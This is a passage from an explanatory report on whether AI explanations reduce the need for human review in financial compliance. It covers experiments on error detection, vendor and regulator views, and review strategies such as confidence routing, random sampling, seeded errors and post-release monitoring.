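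These figures show why it is useful to separate trying to check an answer from succeeding. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of research on how people deal with plausible but false AI answers, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) distinguish between doubting an answer, trying to check it, succeeding in checking it, and acting on it. Nearly all the studies they reviewed measured whether people acted on the AI's answer, but few measured whether people doubted it first. In their view, sources reduce the effort of checking, while an explanation may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. This is close to the verification-cost account from the maze experiments.

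Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment also accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (70% of the time, compared with 83% when it was consistent). Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were contradictory. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. The researchers hadn't planned the contradictions, so those three questions may have differed in other ways too.

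Still, most people accepted the wrong answer even when the numbers that disproved it were in the same paragraph. A reviewer could just as easily miss the 96% in the draft report. The explanations also came from OpenAI's GPT-4o in the summer of 2024. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, so reviewers may get fewer such warnings when an answer is wrong.

### Three paragraphs or an AI's explanation

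Passages from the original document can save nearly as much time as an explanation. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, asked 162 members of the American public to check facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. The facts included where a study took place and what it found. On average, 30% were wrong.

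One group could open the full article. A second saw the three paragraphs whose words best matched the AI's answer, as ranked by a standard search method. The third saw a language model's explanation of the answer. The last two rows of the table are estimates calculated from the published averages, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers in each group were wrong.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
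| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| AI answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 41% |

Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly among the three groups, but the group that saw explanations caught far fewer errors than either of the other two, much as in the earlier example of 100 alerts.

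As in the example of the invented bank, extra speed is more useful to a firm with a backlog. But at these speeds and catch rates, a person would catch about 17 errors an hour with the full article, 26 with the paragraphs and 17 with the explanations. Even a firm with a backlog would therefore catch no more errors with explanations than with full articles.

The experiment's design put explanations at a disadvantage. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer. Some of its explanations disputed the answer anyway, and the researchers kept them. Participants in this group also couldn't open the article, so they had nothing to check the explanation against. Explanations that gave the case for and against each answer might have worked better. But a model that drafts a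 suspicious activity report and then explains its draft is also justifying an answer, so the experiment is less artificial than it sounds.

Accuracy also depended on the type of fact. For short facts, such as the location of a study, people did about equally well with the full article, paragraphs or explanations. For lists and summaries, people with the full article did better than those with explanations and slightly better than those with paragraphs, though the difference from paragraphs could be due to chance. In compliance work, three paragraphs may be enough to check the date of a payment, but a claim about a customer's behaviour over eleven years could depend on records that a search for matching words would miss.

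People who saw the explanations trusted them no more than others trusted the article or the paragraphs, but they trusted the AI behind the answers more. A bank that asked its analysts how much they trusted the explanations could therefore miss this effect.

### Evidence on the same screen

A comparison of two experiments suggests that people check more when the evidence is right in front of them. In Warren, Shklovski and colleagues' *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 participants each looked at eight claims, including one that a wind turbine could never generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI system judged each claim true or false, stated how certain it was, and was wrong about half of them. Participants could open the two documents it had used on the same page, then chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

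Some participants also saw reasons for the verdict, and others saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty, such as a conflict between the two documents.

| | No explanation | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People who opened every document | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Right verdicts used | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Wrong verdicts used | 36% | 39% | 32% |

In this experiment, explanations clearly made people open less of the evidence, but they had no significant effect on which verdicts people used, and people did not accept noticeably more errors. The experiment could have missed a small effect. The reasons quoted the documents, so people who read them had already seen part of the evidence. Some participants also reported using the reasons to spot mistakes in the AI's logic.

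An analyst might not do as well as the participants. "Do more research" was a safe choice for them because they didn't have to do it, while an analyst who asks for more evidence usually has to find it. The researchers also designed the task to focus attention on whether the AI was right, and told participants that the documents were reasonably reliable.

Only three of the 208 participants opened no documents, while most of Kim and colleagues' participants never opened a source. Warren and colleagues attribute this partly to the documents being on the same page instead of behind links to other websites. That seems plausible, but neither experiment varied how easy the evidence was to reach, and the tasks differed in other ways. If they are right, a bank should show the five incoming payments next to the claim about them instead of making the reviewer open another system.

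A simpler approach is to add a label warning that AI can make mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues found the evidence for such warnings weak and mixed. In one trial, medical students took ChatGPT's diagnostic advice about as readily with a standard warning as without one. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising. In another study, they improved error detection across three kinds of task. This suggests that a bank would do better to tell analysts about a specific weakness in AI drafts, such as frequent errors in totals, than to tell them to be careful. Blanchard and colleagues caution that the evidence is still limited, and that researchers have rarely studied how people use an organisation's own chatbot in real life.

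### Reasons for a judgement

Written reasons seem to influence people most when there is no record to check. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes a field experiment at MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. In the experiment, 72 experts and 156 other volunteers screened 48 real entries to a health equity competition to decide which should go on to the next round. They worked without AI, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with a recommendation and written reasons.

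Screeners with AI were nine percentage points more likely to fail an entry. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on objective grounds, meaning checkable facts, adding written reasons didn't significantly change how often screeners agreed. When the grounds were subjective, screeners followed the advice 12 percentage points more often if it came with reasons. Experts and non-experts responded similarly, so expertise didn't protect people from a persuasive argument.

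The researchers also tracked mouse clicks. Screeners who clicked more while looking at an objective recommendation to fail an entry were more likely to override it, especially if the recommendation came with reasons. The reasons may have given screeners something specific to examine, but screeners may also have clicked more because they already disagreed. An override can be wrong, so this result doesn't show that the reasons helped anyone catch errors.

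A later version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 screening decisions. Lane and colleagues report that screeners did better with either kind of AI advice than with none, but that reasons didn't improve their decisions further. They also found signs that reasons may have led screeners to reject more unconventional projects with high potential.

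Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* (2026), a technology company's summary of the research, reports that screeners agreed with about 75% of AI recommendations whether or not they came with reasons. People working without AI made the recommended decision 54% of the time. The article also reports that reasons suppressed "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects bad advice, and that screeners given reasons turned down more projects that a panel of four experts would have kept. It gives no figure for how many productive overrides were lost.

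Okoone also reports that adding reasons cancelled the improvement from AI advice, which conflicts with the researchers' summary. In both accounts, the reasons didn't improve decisions. But the benchmark was a matter of opinion, because nobody knows whether the rejected projects would have succeeded.

A compliance analyst faces similar uncertainty when deciding whether a customer's activity is suspicious enough to report. The analyst can check the first four claims in the draft report against records, at least in part, but has to judge the last one, and a fluent argument might influence that judgment most. At MIT Solve, the reasons increased agreement with recommendations to fail an entry but not with recommendations to pass one. If analysts reacted the same way, reasons for reporting a customer would sway them more than reasons for closing an alert. That would lead the bank to report more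 innocent customers, but not to close more alerts on guilty ones.

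## Has explainability led firms to check less, and what do they do instead?

The evidence doesn't show whether explainability has led firms to check less. None of the surveys, experiments and field studies described so far compares a firm's review hours, review rate or number of reviewers before and after it introduced explanations. Firms that want to check less can, for example, review only the riskiest cases or a random sample, whether or not their AI explains its outputs.

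The closest evidence that explainability reduces checking comes from OCBC, where analysts said written narratives let them judge alerts sooner. Their impression doesn't show how many minutes they saved.

A firm can also need more reviewers even when each case takes less time to check. Suppose a bank reviews 1,000 alerts a week at 20 minutes each, which takes about 333 hours. Explanations cut each review to 15 minutes, and the bank responds by monitoring more customers, which raises alerts to 1,500 a week. Reviews now take 375 hours a week.

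A smaller review team would also be weak evidence that explanations reduced checking if the bank had introduced a more accurate model at the same time, because the improved accuracy alone could account for the cut.

City News Service's *Global AI Regulatory Framework, Human Oversight Urged Amid Tech Boom* (2026) reports that the chairman of Agricultural Bank of China told a forum in Shanghai that the bank transfers the abilities of large models into smaller, interpretable ones for credit decisions. According to the same article, executives at the forum agreed that human intervention was non-negotiable. Public statements like these can't show how much checking happens, but nothing in them suggests that explainable models have replaced reviewers.

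### What vendors claim

Companies that sell compliance software often present built-in explanations as a way to avoid manual work. In FinTech Global's *Governing AI without slowing down*, Rick Grashel, co-founder of the software company Red Oak, said that firms whose AI tools lack built-in explainability or traceability "inevitably require manual review layers". He argued that designing systems for compliance from the start largely removes the conflict between governance and speed.

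The article gives no review hours or staff numbers to support this. Even if Grashel is right that unexplained AI forces firms to add reviewers, explanations might not let them remove reviewers. A bank may still keep them because it wants someone to be accountable or because the law requires human review.

Janet Bastiman, chief data scientist at Napier AI, which sells anti-money-laundering software, said that AI without explainability at its core will slow analysts down. But she still wanted a person to review the reasoning behind each high-risk alert and take responsibility for the decision. For low-risk cases, she wanted spot checks and sampling.

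Experiments give mixed support for the claim that explanations speed up review. The online retailer's fraud analysts took longer when they had both explanations and scores than when they had only scores. The people checking facts about threatened animals worked faster with an AI's explanation than with the full article, but they caught far fewer errors.

Another vendor, CleverChain, cited a 2025 survey by ComplyAdvantage, in which 91% of financial institutions were willing to trade explainability for efficiency. If that figure is reliable, most firms think of explanations as something that costs them efficiency, which is the opposite of the sales pitch. (CleverChain thinks those firms are mistaken. It also sells the alternative.)

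The vendors are more convincing when they describe particular features. Theta Lake's software monitors employees' messages and, when it flags possible collusion, can highlight the words that triggered the flag, such as "keep this between you and me". A reviewer can find that phrase in seconds and knows which conversation to read, but still has to work out whether the employees were fixing a price or had an innocent reason for secrecy.

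CleverChain warned that the most common and least visible failure in compliance is attributing something to the right name but the wrong legal person. Explanations can easily hide this error. An AI system might report that a customer has a fraud conviction and link to a news article about a different person with the same name. The explanation would be clear and the source real, so a reviewer who didn't compare dates of birth would probably accept it.

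### Do reviewers need explanations?

Many experts think reviewers need explanations to do their job, which is a reason to have both explanations and human review. In 2025 MIT Sloan Management Review and the consulting firm BCG asked 30 AI experts whether they agreed that effective human oversight reduces the need for explainability. 77% (about 23 people) disagreed or strongly disagreed, according to Data Privacy Brasil's *AI Explainability* (2025), a reprint of the resulting article.

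The panel did not vote on whether explainability reduces the need for human oversight. Someone could consistently believe that it does while denying that oversight reduces the need for explainability. A loan officer may need the model's reasons to review a refusal properly, and a bank whose model gives good reasons may need to review fewer refusals.

Most panellists, though, described explainability and human oversight as complementary. Sameer Gupta of DBS Bank said that without clear insight into how an AI system reaches its conclusions, oversight becomes superficial and people become a rubber stamp. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore likewise thought that opacity could encourage rubber-stamping over time.

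The research supports them only in part. The Allegheny call workers corrected faulty risk scores that came without reasons, and the lung specialists investigated unexplained circles on a scan. Both groups had the original evidence and enough time to look at it. In several experiments, explanations led people to follow wrong outputs more closely. Access to the evidence may therefore matter more than the model's reasons, although a reviewer looking for a fault in the model, such as a bias against older customers, would struggle without those reasons.

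Some panellists valued explainability less. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management called it "a fallacy", arguing that AI systems have become about as complex as the human brain. Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute said that explanations are sometimes impossible, and that firms then have to rely on strong oversight and expertise. A panel of 30 people chosen by the organisers can show which arguments experts make, but not which are right.

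The article recommends that AI systems produce evidence for and against their results, which might help with the problem of explanations that only justify an answer. It also recommends comparing how often reviewers reject outputs in practice with how often they did so in testing. This comparison is easy to make, but it can miss a serious decline in how many errors reviewers catch. The invented bank's analysts reject about 41 of every 1,000 recommendations, of which 12 are wrong and 29 are right. If explanations lowered the share of wrong recommendations they catch from 60% to 30%, they would reject about 35, and a drop that small could easily be chance.

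### Regulators who care more about results

A third view is that good results matter more than either explanations or human review. British regulators have moved some way towards this view. On 19 October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in firms' use of AI. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports a warning that adding human review doesn't automatically reduce risk, because it can give firms false comfort while problems with the model or its governance remain. The FCA also criticised firms that explain how a model works but don't demonstrate good outcomes, though that criticism was about what firms tell their customers.

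The FCA suggests that firms relying too much on people stepping in consider changing the model or how they use it, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). For example, if Marta's loan officer keeps finding late payments that another bank caused, the lender would do better to correct the payment data before the model uses it than to hire more officers to look for such errors.

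None of this means firms should drop their reviewers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) explains that the FCA's examples create no new requirements. It also reports that the FCA lists clearly defined human oversight and escalation triggers among the common features of firms that deploy AI safely.

International regulators have raised similar doubts. Executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial regulators worldwide, suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important than keeping a human in the loop (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). The following month, the FSB began consulting on 12 sound practices for AI (Bacudo, 2026, *FSB consults on sound AI practices for financial firms*). According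 to Chipo P's reply to the consultation, *Chipo P independent response*, explainability is the eighth practice and human oversight the tenth. Chipo P objects that both depend on human judgement after the AI has produced its output, and argues for independent verification when the output is produced.

The Bank of England and the FCA also run an AI Consortium, where people from banks, technology companies and universities discuss these problems without speaking for their employers. At its February meeting, members debated whether a "human in the loop" was enough for complex systems. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record one member's view that errors may become hard to detect, so firms may have to monitor a system's individual components in real time instead of its outputs. For the invented customer's alert, that could mean checking separately whether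 the software retrieved the right account, added up the payments correctly and found the contract for the flat.

By June, one of the Consortium's working groups had defined explainability by its results, as understanding how decisions are made and whether systems behave as intended. The Bank of England's minutes of the June meeting list human review, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and auditable records as ways to achieve it. On that definition, explainability can't replace the reviewer, because the reviewer is part of what makes the system explainable. EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), a copy of the same record, notes that members also wanted firms to test the whole system as well as its parts, because suppliers can update one model without the others.

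After a bank closes a money-laundering alert, it seldom learns whether that decision was right. The case for judging AI systems by their results is therefore weakest in alert review, where banks would most like to save analysts' time.

### Choosing which cases to review

Review by risk means sending human reviewers the cases where a mistake would do the most harm. An opinion piece in The Business Times suggests considering the effect on the customer, the value at risk, whether the action can be reversed, and how uncertain the AI is. A suspected fraud, a rejected loan or a large transfer to a new recipient might then need human review, while an AI agent that assembles documents within strict limits might not.

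Suppose that a tenth of the invented bank's alerts would cost it €182,000 each if it closed them wrongly, and the rest would cost €2,000 each. The average is still €20,000. If errors are equally common in both groups, reviewing only the expensive tenth prevents 91% of the losses that reviewing everything would prevent. Reviewing the rest would cost the bank about €21 more per alert than it saved.

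Choosing which cases to review by their individual size misses harm that is spread across many small cases. Money launderers deliberately split large sums into small payments, so a rule based on the size of each payment would let through the customers a bank most needs to catch. The bank could look at each customer's total instead, but launderers also use several accounts.

Routing by confidence sends people the recommendations with the lowest confidence scores. Suppose 1,000 recommendations contain 20 errors, and 12 of the errors are among the 100 lowest-scoring recommendations. The table uses the invented bank's usual figures, including a loss of €20,000 for every missed error. The total cost covers reviews, missed errors and correct recommendations that analysts overturn.

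| What the analysts review | Errors caught | Errors missed | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 1,000 | 12.0 | 8.0 | €205,000 |
| The 100 least confident | 7.2 | 12.8 | €260,000 |
| 100 at random | 1.2 | 18.8 | €380,000 |
| None | 0 | 20.0 | €400,000 |

Routing catches 60% as many errors as full review with a tenth of the work. At these values, the bank would still do better to review everything, because the 900 confident recommendations contain eight errors. Skipping them would save money only if they contained three errors or fewer.

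When a bank sends only low-confidence cases to reviewers, it misses errors the model makes with high confidence. Explanations can't help catch these errors because nobody reads them for cases that skip review. Confidence scores can also become unreliable when criminals change their methods. The model may then make more errors while its scores stay just as high, so the bank has to review some high-confidence cases too.

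### Random samples

How much a random sample reveals about the error rate depends on its size. Suppose a bank picks 600 of its AI outputs at random and reviewers find no errors. The true error rate could still be about 0.5%. At that rate each output has a 99.5% chance of being right, and the chance that all 600 are right is

0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

At any higher rate, a clean sample would be even less likely. The result is therefore consistent, at about 95% confidence, with an error rate anywhere from zero to 0.5%. When a sample has no errors, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives the approximate upper limit.

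If the invented bank produces 100,000 outputs a year, an error rate of 0.5% would mean 500 errors. That rate is also above 0.37%, the level below which the bank would do better to stop reviewing. To show with the same confidence that its error rate was below 0.37%, the bank would need to review about 800 cases without finding an error, which would cost €24,000 at €30 each.

That calculation assumes the reviewers notice every error in the sample. If they catch only 60%, finding no errors in 600 cases is consistent with an error rate of up to about 0.83%. The bank could have two analysts judge each case separately. Together they would catch 84% of errors if their mistakes were unrelated, but two people with the same training may well overlook the same errors.

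Samples also often miss rare faults. A fault that affects one output in 2,000 has about a 26% chance of appearing in a sample of 600. If the fault affects customers of one bank, as Marta's did, sampling those customers separately would reveal it much sooner, but somebody would first have to suspect a problem there. A clean sample from March also provides little evidence about a model the vendor updated in April.

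### Planting mistakes

If a firm plants 50 known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real cases and reviewers catch 40, the measured catch rate is 80%. With only 50 errors, chance can affect that rate a lot, and the 95% interval is about 67 to 89% using Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions.

Firms can also use the catch rate to estimate how many real errors reviewers missed. If reviewers found 12 in the same period and caught 80% of all errors, there were about 15 in total, so they missed about three. The two ends of the interval give a range of about one to six missed errors.

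A firm could test whether explanations make its own analysts more or less careful by seeding the same kinds of errors in cases with and without explanations and comparing the catch rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the catch rate from 80% to 70%, it would need about 290 seeded errors in each group. Detecting a drop from 60% to 56%, which would be enough to cancel the invented bank's saving from quicker reviews, would take about 2,400 in each group, and a small bank could need years to collect that many.

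The results also depend on which errors the firm thinks to plant. If it plants obvious ones, such as a payment with an extra zero, analysts may catch most of them and still fail to notice that a conviction belongs to someone else with the same name. Errors that reviewers caught in the past are more realistic, but they leave out the kinds that nobody has caught. Analysts who know about the test may also read more carefully for a while, which helps the firm but makes the measured catch rate higher than it would be in ordinary weeks.

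Planting mistakes can also be dangerous in practice. If the bank plants a recommendation to close an alert on a customer who really is suspicious, and the analyst accepts it, someone has to stop the alert from closing. The bank therefore needs a reliable list of the mistakes it planted.

### Monitoring after release

Firms can also let outputs take effect and monitor the results. Mondaq's *Cultures Reshaped By Automation* lists safeguards from a 2025 survey of financial firms by the accounting firm EY and the Institute of International Finance, an industry association. These safeguards include performance monitoring, alerts from system logs, backup systems, limits on what the AI may do, and kill switches that turn it off.

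How much harm this prevents depends on how quickly somebody notices a fault. Suppose the invented bank closes 200 alerts a day automatically, and a faulty update raises the error rate from 2% to 5%. That adds six wrongly closed alerts a day. Up to 180 could build up before a monthly check caught the fault, compared with 42 before a weekly one.

To react that quickly, a bank usually has to watch things it can measure immediately, such as the share of alerts the system closes or the number of missing inputs. A broken data feed would probably show up in those figures, but a new laundering method that the model doesn't detect might leave them unchanged.

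Turning a system off can also do harm. At the AI Consortium's February meeting, members gave the example of a kill switch that stops a faulty system but also holds up payments across the financial system. CleverChain recommends a more limited safeguard, a fixed rule outside the model that decides whether to approve, escalate or close a case. If the AI proposes closing an alert on a customer with a fraud conviction, the rule sends the alert to a person anyway. But the rule relies on the facts it is given, so it would fail if the AI had missed the conviction.

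The FCA expects firms to report near misses as well as significant AI failures, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). A wrong output that a reviewer catches before it takes effect is an obvious near miss. A bank that stops reviewing AI outputs therefore loses one of its best sources of information about how the AI fails.

Firms nevertheless seem likely to move in this direction. The Mills Review, a report on AI in retail finance that the FCA published in July 2026, describes five roles for people (listed in Mondaq's *The Mills Review*, 2026). In the fourth, a person approves key steps, and in the fifth, the AI carries out approved actions while a person monitors it. Firms still broadly keep people in the loop but are testing and introducing more autonomous systems, according to Mondaq's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts A Course For AI-Enabled Retail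 Financial Services* (2026).

A firm that monitors instead of approving needs good records, because it will discover some mistakes only after they have affected customers. CleverChain recommends keeping the inputs, the sources and when the system retrieved them, the version of the firm's policy that applied, the output, and the reason for any override. With those records, Marta's bank could search for everyone it refused because of the same mishandled direct debits, instead of correcting only the refusals of customers who complained.
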